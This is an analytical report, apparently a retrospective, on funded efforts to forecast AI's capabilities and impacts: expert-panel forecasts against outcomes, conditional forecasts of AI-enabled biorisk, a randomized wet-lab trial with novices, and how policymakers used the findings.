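Good Judgment objected that many of them had expected an early win for reasons unrelated to skill. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems now answer different questions, so the benchmark relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare them. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps a lot. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one might win by luck. For example, if 20 systems each had a 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one lucky win would be 64%.

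These are good reasons to be careful about what a win would mean, but they don't make the summary wrong. Superforecasters did give the earliest date, and the same passage noted that people disagreed about the milestone's importance. The summary left out why they disagreed, which readers needed to know to interpret the 2028 date.

Good Judgment also described superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on questions from prediction markets. The superforecasters' error score was 0.40 and the AI system's was 0.59. The AI's error was nearly 50% larger, which is the same as saying the superforecasters' error was about a third smaller. Good Judgment's wording favours its own product, just as "bullish" made for a more striking summary.

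### Forecasts by other groups

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a longer record, since its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so their error about AI did not reflect a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

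Accurate short-term forecasts don't show that someone is right about the long term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, questions that resolve in 2030 will help show whether people who forecast accurately five to eight years ahead view long-term risks differently from those who don't.

Epoch AI's review covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest, Sage's website, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, who had led the impacts call, came third.

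| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
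| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while LEAP's experts, who answered months later, were nearly ten points too low. Its median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them, and too high on the fifth. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later. So forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about where AI is heading, as the tournament's two camps did.

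The group also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, because of the low forecast for weapons.

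The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates the true figure at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

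### Which way the errors lean

When the panel was wrong about capabilities, it clearly tended to underestimate progress. Progress on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium Prize Problems was faster than the median expert predicted, and the same is almost certainly true of time horizons. The tournament showed the same tendency in an earlier group of experts.

Part of the reason the forecasts look too low is that they are being checked early. If AI has already reached the level forecast for 2030 by 2026, that forecast was clearly too low, but nobody can show that a forecast for 2030 was too high until 2030. A check in December 2026 will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high, even if the panel has no bias. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 and the tournament's 38 questions avoid this problem because their dates have passed. Their results also suggest underestimation,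 so a real tendency to forecast too low is likely, although the FrontierMath error was modest.

The evidence on adoption is much thinner and doesn't show that forecasts were consistently too high or too low. The panel's 2025 forecast for work hours was probably too low, but it started from a bad baseline. In Epoch AI's review, forecasters greatly underestimated what customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology. High revenue doesn't show that use is widespread, since a few companies and programmers can spend a great deal.

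Better evidence should come after 2027, the earliest year covered by several of the panel's forecasts about AI use. In addition to the forecasts of 8% of work hours and 4% of electricity, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips that year and AI-discovered drugs to bring in 1.6% of sales from newly approved drugs.

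## Forecasts and tests of catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy wanted forecasts of AI's risks as well as its uses, especially forecasts conditional on a test result. A company can test a new model in days, but the score alone doesn't measure how likely a disaster has become. Forecasters can estimate that likelihood for each possible score before the test, when nobody yet has a reason to explain the result away.

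Suppose a panel estimates a 25% chance that a model will pass some test next year. It puts the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 2% if a model passes and 0.4% if none does. The overall risk is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.4%, or 0.8%, which is 800 expected deaths a year. After the test, the estimate should rise to 2,000 if a model passed or fall to 400 if none did. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year in the first case and 200 in the second. A government that thinks the safeguard too expensive today could therefore promise to introduce it if a model passes.

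If the panel had given 0.8% whatever the test result, the test would be useless for this purpose, however difficult it was. A 2024 report by the Forecasting Research Institute had already examined how to find questions whose answers would change people's estimates of AI risk.

A conditional forecast doesn't show that the tested ability causes all of the extra risk. A model that passes early may be a sign that AI is improving quickly in general, and some of the increase from 0.4% to 2% may come from other abilities. A safeguard aimed only at the tested ability would then reduce the risk by less than the difference between the two forecasts.

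### Turning a red line into a test

Open Philanthropy gave the institute $125,000 for its red-line project and later $358,850 for the tripwire project. A tripwire is a capability that triggers a commitment made in advance. For example, a company might promise to add stronger safeguards once a model has that capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

Companies' early tripwires were too vague to test directly. One of Google's would be triggered by a model "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats. To test for this, researchers have to decide who counts as a non-expert, how long participants get, what help a comparison group receives, and how many more people must succeed with the model than without it. They also need a safe task of similar difficulty, because they can't ask anyone to make a weapon.

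Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), the most detailed public account of how to choose tripwires, came from outside the two grants. It proposed six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, and two others for persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and wrote the paper at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

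Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to mark a capability with a plausible route to very large harm, such as a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage. The capability also had to be something that might arrive fairly soon, and the safeguards against it had to be hard enough to need preparation. A company doesn't need a tripwire for a problem it can fix cheaply and quickly, because it can do so at once.

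He also suggested pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, this might test whether a model can guide amateurs through a safe task as difficult as making one. Companies can use cheaper, easier tests in the meantime, because a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval. Once a model passes the easier tests, only a test close to the limit eval can give evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

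Once a test exists, forecasters estimate when a model will pass it and how much the risk of harm would change if one did. Karnofsky recommended forecasting panels for the second estimate because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

Open Philanthropy did not name a publication in its descriptions of the red-line and tripwire grants. The Forecasting Research Institute posted more than a dozen reports and announcements on the Effective Altruism Forum up to November 2025, and none has a title about red lines or tripwires. The institute does some work privately for companies and governments, so it may have delivered results without publishing them. It may also have published them under another name, and the most likely candidate is its study of biological risk.

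### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

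The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% a year. The participants then considered 13 things that language models might be able to do by early 2026. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. The median expert thought the yearly risk would be 1.5% if that happened, and the general forecasters gave similar answers. An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

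Most participants thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well virologists and models performed, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. This error was larger than most of the expert panel's errors about test scores, and in the same direction. Models had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, which was strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

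Suppose an expert put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if a match occurred. That expert can't have thought a match by early 2026 was more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once the match occurred, the expert's estimate should have risen to about 1.5%.

However, when the institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier median was for experts alone, while the later one also includes 30 superforecasters. Some forecasters may not have known about o3's score. Others may have decided, once a model had passed, that the test mattered less than they had thought. That would be a serious problem for tripwires, which only work if people still take the result seriously when it arrives.

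The experts thought two kinds of safeguards could remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk above the baseline. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce live influenza virus, and 0.4% if the safeguards were also in place. Developers would have to keep control of leading models and defend them against users who try to trick them into breaking their rules, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders.

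The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4% shortly after the 1.5%, but the two figures are for different scenarios, so the experts did not say that safeguards would cut 1.5% to 0.4%. The forecast also assumes that the strongest models can't be freely downloaded. If comparable models can be, users can remove their safeguards, and most of the protection has to come from screening.

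The study closely resembles the work that Open Philanthropy's two grants paid for, since the researchers turned dangerous capabilities into measurable conditions and forecast their timing and effects. But the Forecasting Research Institute did not name a funder in its announcement or summary memo, and Open Philanthropy did not mention biology when it described the grants. The resemblance isn't enough to count the study as a result of the call.

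### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The virology test measures what a model knows, but it doesn't show whether a person with no training could use that knowledge at a laboratory bench. The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a randomized trial from June to August 2025, with a design close to what Karnofsky meant by a limit eval. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which announced its funding in *Latest from the FMF*. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the trial's design.

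The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together represent the main steps in making a virus. They were randomly split into a group of 76 who could use only the internet and a group of 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

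Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference is not statistically significant, and one more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal. The confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models greatly reducing the success rate or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them.

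Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would raise the share of participants who succeed from about 7% to 12%.

The other results suggest that models helped a little. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with models got further on 21. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a single analysis and estimated that models raise success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a 25% decrease to a 2.6-fold increase. They chose this analysis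 only after seeing how few people had finished.

As in Merali's second trial, people with strong models did much worse than the models' own test scores would suggest. Part of the reason may be how people used the models. Forty percent never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more were no more successful. The models also made mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice.

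### What the trial changed

The institute had asked its 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared those predictions with the outcome.

| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
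| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. A 27% success rate with models would have meant about 21 successes, but there were four. They may have been less wrong about how much models help, since going from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but the ratio between their two figures, 1.3, is the closest to the later estimate of 1.4.

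Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the trial's results and estimated the risk of an outbreak again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues think this shows growing consensus, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group.

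The forecasters also estimated the risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with models, it would be 1.3%.

These answers suggest that the forecasters thought most of the risk depends little on novices. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% stay fixed and the other 0.1 grows in proportion to novices' success. A fivefold rise in success then gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1, or 0.7%, and a tenfold rise gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The fixed part could include laboratory accidents, which counted as human-caused, and attacks by people who already have the skills. The fixed part also explains why a disappointing result for novices lowered the estimates so little.

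The trial is good evidence that the scenario in which half of non-experts can produce influenza virus had not occurred by mid-2025. Only about one participant in twenty finished the core tasks with a model's help, even though the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and had simplified parts of the work. The 1.5% forecast still applies, because it depended on models passing the virology test, which they had done. Forecasters in the July study considered these two conditions for higher risk separately, so the study has no forecast for a world where models match leading virologists' knowledge but help novices little. The later estimate of 0.2% comes closest, although its forecasters were not choosing between the two conditions.

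The trial also did not include people with real training. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they may gain more from it than novices do. They also warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, partly because later models and tools are better. The best models in the trial were more than a year old by December 2026.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had just learned that they had overestimated the models, and they may have overcorrected by predicting such slow progress. Only another trial can show whether they are right, and the public may not see every result. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers will probably remain unpublished for security or commercial reasons.

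### The expert panel on disasters

The institute usually studies risks in separate projects so that it can recruit specialists, as its staff explained in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. But in Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked its general panel of AI experts about risks.

The largest disaster in the survey would kill over a tenth of the world's population (now more than 800 million people) within five years. The table shows the median expert's forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe of this size and for losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI.

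| Median expert forecast | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

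The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the first three rows as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That figure is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting.

With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Medians don't combine exactly, but these figures are roughly consistent with a 5% risk from other causes, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic, with AI adding 2 percentage points if progress is slow and 10 if it is rapid. Some forecasters rejected this division because they expected AI to play some part in almost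 any catastrophe.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which puts the experts' overall chance by then at about 31%. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon, the subject of the biological study, ranked lower.

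Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, whereas the panel's estimates were 1% to 5% by 2050. A catastrophe in the MIT paper could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The damage figure matches the panel's smaller disaster, not its larger one.

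The cybercrime forecasts are surprisingly low. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert's forecasts for 2031 imply growth of about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast even for rapid progress. Experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more with rapid progress. They may have expected growth to slow for reasons unrelated to AI, but their explanations were mostly about AI making fraud easier through faked voices and videos, automated targeting and personalised messages.

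The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, already are, and the median expert's overall forecast was for little change. With rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Experts who expected more countries to become authoritarian thought AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship. The institute compared the rapid-progress forecast with the overall forecast, not with a slow-progress one, so the difference between rapid and slow progress could be larger than these forecasts suggest.

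Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and experts gave a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute did not count this because both models had already been released. Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This is closer to what the survey asked about, but it is unclear whether agreeing to a request counts as being restricted by a government. Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought models were already dangerous enough to prompt one. The June order suggests they were right about that, even if the forecast question stays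 unresolved for years.

### Can anyone check these numbers?

Nobody can directly check whether the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of ten years without one is 97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher, so a decade without an epidemic would only slightly favour the lower figure. It would take about 190 such years to favour 0.3% by ten to one, and the risk would not stay constant for that long. A single epidemic would favour 1.5% by five to one, but that evidence would come only after 100,000 people had died.

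The Brier score does little to distinguish between forecasts of rare events. If no epidemic happens in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, even though the second forecast implies five times as many expected deaths.

The median can also greatly understate the risk. Before the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Expected deaths depend on the average, which a few high estimates can dominate. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 1.1%. The result then depends heavily on whether to trust the tenth person, and their record on ordinary forecasts may not settle that. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's 0.3%.

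One alternative is to split a disaster into steps and estimate each one. Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) uses this method to estimate risk from capability tests, and the institute helped run a survey of forecasters for it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts because risk can't be calculated directly from a model's abilities. The nuclear industry has dealt with this problem similarly. The experts study and discuss the evidence, then give a best guess and a range for each step, and the researchers combine these estimates.

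This makes some of the numbers checkable. For example, a trial can measure how often novices succeed, though not how many people would try to cause an epidemic. The method also shows where two people disagree. But the final figure is only as reliable as its least reliable step, and it may omit routes to disaster that nobody has thought of.

Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered using skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for subject experts. Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts of the Active Site trial, which offers some support for this idea, but Parry and colleagues caution that a single noisy result isn't enough to show whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of biology. Participants also discussed having language models simulate the experts. Some worried that this approach was new and lacked empirical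 support, but there was strong interest in testing it.

The first step of the conditional forecasts is easier to test than the last. Researchers can check when a model passed, whether novices improved, and whether forecasters then changed their estimates as they had said they would. The cybercrime question also offers an early check of the panel. Losses near $31 billion for 2026 would better fit the median expert's forecast for rapid progress, and losses near $25 billion would better fit the forecast for slow progress, although fraud can rise or fall for many other reasons.

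## How the findings were used

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that experts from many countries write for governments, relies on the expert panel's forecasts in several places. Economists have cited the panel and used similar scenarios, and Open Philanthropy has funded more work by two of the grantees. In much of the remaining documented use, people repeat a number without basing any decision or further work on it. There is no public record of a government or an AI company changing a policy or safety decision because of a result from the seven impacts grants.

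### What the funder learned and paid for

In its 2025 request for better capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported that evaluators had run several tests from its 2023 benchmark call on leading models before the models were released. For example, the British and American AI safety institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy did not mention the impacts call as a success, but the newest model results it cited came from around the end of 2024, when few of the impacts grantees had published anything.

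Open Philanthropy's main lesson was that tests become less useful as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached human level in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had wanted the hardest tasks to take an expert at least a few hours, but now it wanted tasks that would take world-class experts days or more. It also wanted tests on which a high score would be strong evidence of danger. On many existing tests, a low score suggests that a model is safe, but a high score doesn't establish whether it is dangerous.

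Two ideas from the impacts call reappeared in the new call, which invited work towards trials of how much AI helps novices and towards tracking new capabilities in real use. Cotra, Juniewicz and Nadeau, who had all worked on the 2023 calls, took part in discussions about the new call, so they may have passed on unpublished lessons.

The largest later grant went to the Forecasting Research Institute in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) describes two grants totalling $10.08 million over three years, for research on forecasting existential risks, finding early warning signs and making forecasts more relevant to major policy decisions. That is about five and a half times the total of all seven impacts grants. The panel's forecasts can't have been the reason for the funding, because the institute did not send out its first questions until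 June. Open Philanthropy described the money as continuing its support from December 2022 and did not mention the impacts call.

Merali's funding is a better example of one study leading to another. After his second trial, Coefficient Giving helped pay for ECONbench, a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who will do standard tasks each time a company releases a major model. It is also supporting trials of work that lasts several days, in machine-learning research and scientific discovery. Merali had acknowledged his tasks were short and thought one-off experiments were out of date by the time they appeared.

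ECONbench will have to measure very small changes. If models cut the time for a task by 8% a year, the saving between two releases three months apart is about 2%. Merali's trial with more than 500 people could not distinguish a 9% saving from no saving, and detecting an effect a quarter as large takes about sixteen times as many people. He could use far fewer people by comparing each person's times with their own earlier ones, but people also get faster when they practise similar tasks. Giving some panelists an older model each time would separate the effect of practice from the effect of newer models, as long as companies keep the old models available.

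### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Earlier that month it had closed a call for AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning, on which it had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million. It now expected to fund fewer projects from that call than it had announced.

The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI. Neither notice gives a reason, so the closure is not evidence that the funder was disappointed with the expert panel. As a result of the closure, forecasting projects probably now have to compete with other ways of reaching the same goal. An AI fund, for example, can compare a forecasting survey with technical safety research.

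The fund's closure had no visible effect on the panel in the following months. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the panel's eighth, ninth and tenth waves between April and July 2026, and its three-year grant still had nearly two years left when the fund closed.

In the same call for AI tools, the funder explained what makes a forecast useful for decisions. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to act differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful, because a government can choose whether to introduce the tax. Most of the expert panel's forecasts do not meet this standard. Its forecasts of test scores don't inform any obvious decision, and its conditional forecasts mostly depend on how fast AI progresses, which no single ministry controls.

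### The International AI Safety Report

Murphy and colleagues set up the panel to give policymakers something better than anecdote and speculation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out within months of the panel's first results and uses the panel's forecasts for mathematics, electricity and driverless cars. This is the clearest sign that the panel reached people who write for governments.

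The Safety Report's summary of the findings left out some of their meaning. According to the report, experts expect the use of driverless vehicles to be "still limited" in 2030. The median expert had predicted that they would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips, compared with 0.27% in late 2024. That is limited in a sense, but about 74 times the earlier share. A transport official who read only the summary could conclude that there was little to prepare for.

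The Safety Report gives the panel's FrontierMath forecasts correctly, as 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, but describes the problems as undergraduate-level. Its own technical notes put about half of the problems at graduate level and describe the hardest quarter as research questions that can take leading mathematicians days. Calling the problems undergraduate-level makes the experts seem to expect much less of AI than they did.

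A third example comes from a separate pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, described in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

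| Group | Median chance | If AI outdoes researchers on month-long projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The Safety Report gives the figures in the first column and then adds that forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. Only the superforecasters' estimates did, as the experts' median hardly moved. It calls the study a pilot but doesn't mention that only 18 people took part. METR had described the results as suggestive and warned that its experts were not representative of AI specialists. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

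The passage also omits the disagreement most relevant to governments, which was about how faster AI progress would affect society. The experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about faster progress itself once they assumed that AI had outdone the researchers. But for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap.

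None of these slips overturns the Safety Report's general conclusion that experts disagree about how fast AI will change, but anyone relying on a particular number would need to check the original study. The Safety Report also lists the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world performance as poorly understood. Open Philanthropy had made the impacts call more than two years earlier to help with that problem.

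### Economists and a policy brief

The panel also influenced later research, partly because some of the same people carried it out. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), also produced with Open Philanthropy funding, cited the panel and used similar descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. This time, respondents gave their own probability of each scenario, which avoids the confusion over the panel's 23%. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

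They then examined why experts disagreed about the long-run economy. Differences over how highly capable AI would affect the economy mattered more than differences over how soon it would arrive. This supports the main idea behind the impacts call, that people can agree about AI's abilities and still expect very different effects.

Karger and colleagues also asked respondents about the effects of six government policies and whether they supported each one. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported broad measures as well as retraining.

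The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where Karger works, published the study as a working paper and noted that the views were not its own. The researchers also thanked people at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, for comments at a seminar. The seminar shows that officials have seen the work, but not that they have used it. A change to the office's growth forecast that cited the survey would count as use.

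*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites Merali's translation trial in an argument against new regulation. It repeats his figures accurately, including the claim that less skilled translators gained about four times as much as more skilled ones. That comparison uses seconds saved, and the gap is much smaller as a share of each group's working time. The brief also leaves out how short the texts were.

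The International Center for Law & Economics concludes in a brief that the research gives limited support for regulation based on widespread job losses. Merali's trial can't show whether such losses will occur, because faster translators could lead to more translation or to fewer translators. The brief's case on jobs depends on better evidence, including the Danish pay records.

### Headlines and company decisions

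The biological study received the most dramatic coverage, although nothing firmly links it to the impacts call. A July 2025 TIME article, reposted by WISH Pittsburgh, had a headline about a fivefold increase in the risk of a human-caused pandemic. The forecast increase depended on models reaching certain abilities. Further down, the article explained that rare events are hard to forecast and that the forecasters had misjudged how fast AI was progressing.

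The headline was a fair reading at the time, because a model had already matched the virologists, but it is now misleading. Someone who remembers only the headline would think that experts had raised their estimates fivefold, but the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed later that year gave a median risk no higher than the original baseline.

The study probably didn't alert AI companies to the danger either, since the article reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised it. There is no public record of a company using the study, the expert panel or Merali's trials to set a threshold in its safety framework. Companies or governments may have used private work by the institute, but outsiders can't check this.

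Researchers used forecasting to interpret the laboratory trial. According to Parry and colleagues, Active Site contacted the institute in August 2025, during the last month of the trial, and the institute then collected predictions of the results. Because the forecasters made their predictions beforehand, readers could see how surprising the low success rates were. The predictions changed how people understood the trial, but no safety decision is known to have followed.

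Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI productivity improvements* reprinted without comment the abstract of Merali's second trial, which includes the 20% estimate for US productivity and the split between compute and algorithms. The abstract gives no margin of error for either. In an online summary, Merali contrasted the 20% with a figure of about 0.5% from Acemoglu, although the calculation Merali was updating gives about 0.7%.

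### Too slow, or aimed at no decision?

Impact studies may arrive too late. Open Philanthropy announced an upcoming panel in May 2024, and the panel's first results appeared 18 months later, in November 2025. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold in that time. Karger and colleagues write that research on jobs has struggled to keep up because AI spreads faster than researchers normally collect data.

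The Safety Report had the same problem. It described AI systems that completed 30-minute software tasks 80% of the time and suggested they might manage tasks of several hours by 2027. METR measured just over three hours in May 2026. A government that expected such systems only in 2027 would have had less time to prepare than it thought.

Slowness can't be the whole explanation. Merali published his translation trial in September 2024, about two months after the date of his award, and there is no sign that it affected a decision either. Cybench had users because evaluators were about to test particular models and could run it on each new one. A trial measures how much particular models help people, so researchers have to recruit people again for each new model. ECONbench and the expert panel's repeated questions are attempts to solve this problem. Even Cybench is only a partial success, because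 running a test before a release does not show that the result changed the release.

Patience may be warranted because research often changes decisions indirectly. An official may read the Safety Report, become less sure that AI will have little effect, and later support a policy without citing any study. Some findings also keep their value as models change. Rethink Priorities recorded how Americans used language models in 2024, a baseline that nobody can collect now. A conditional forecast can become more useful with time because it matters most once its condition is met.

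This is a good reason to keep funding baselines and conditional forecasts, but a weaker defence of estimates of how much one old model helped, or of forecasts that are already out of date. It is also hard to disprove, because nobody can distinguish an untraceable influence from no influence.

In its 2026 call for forecasting tools, the funder favored applicants who could show that decision-makers wanted their work. Researchers could go further by asking an official, before starting a study, which decision it might affect and what result would change that decision. The funder also expected AI systems to match or beat the best human forecasters soon, which would make forecasts cheaper and faster. Faster forecasts would help with the delay, but the funder warned that a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers.
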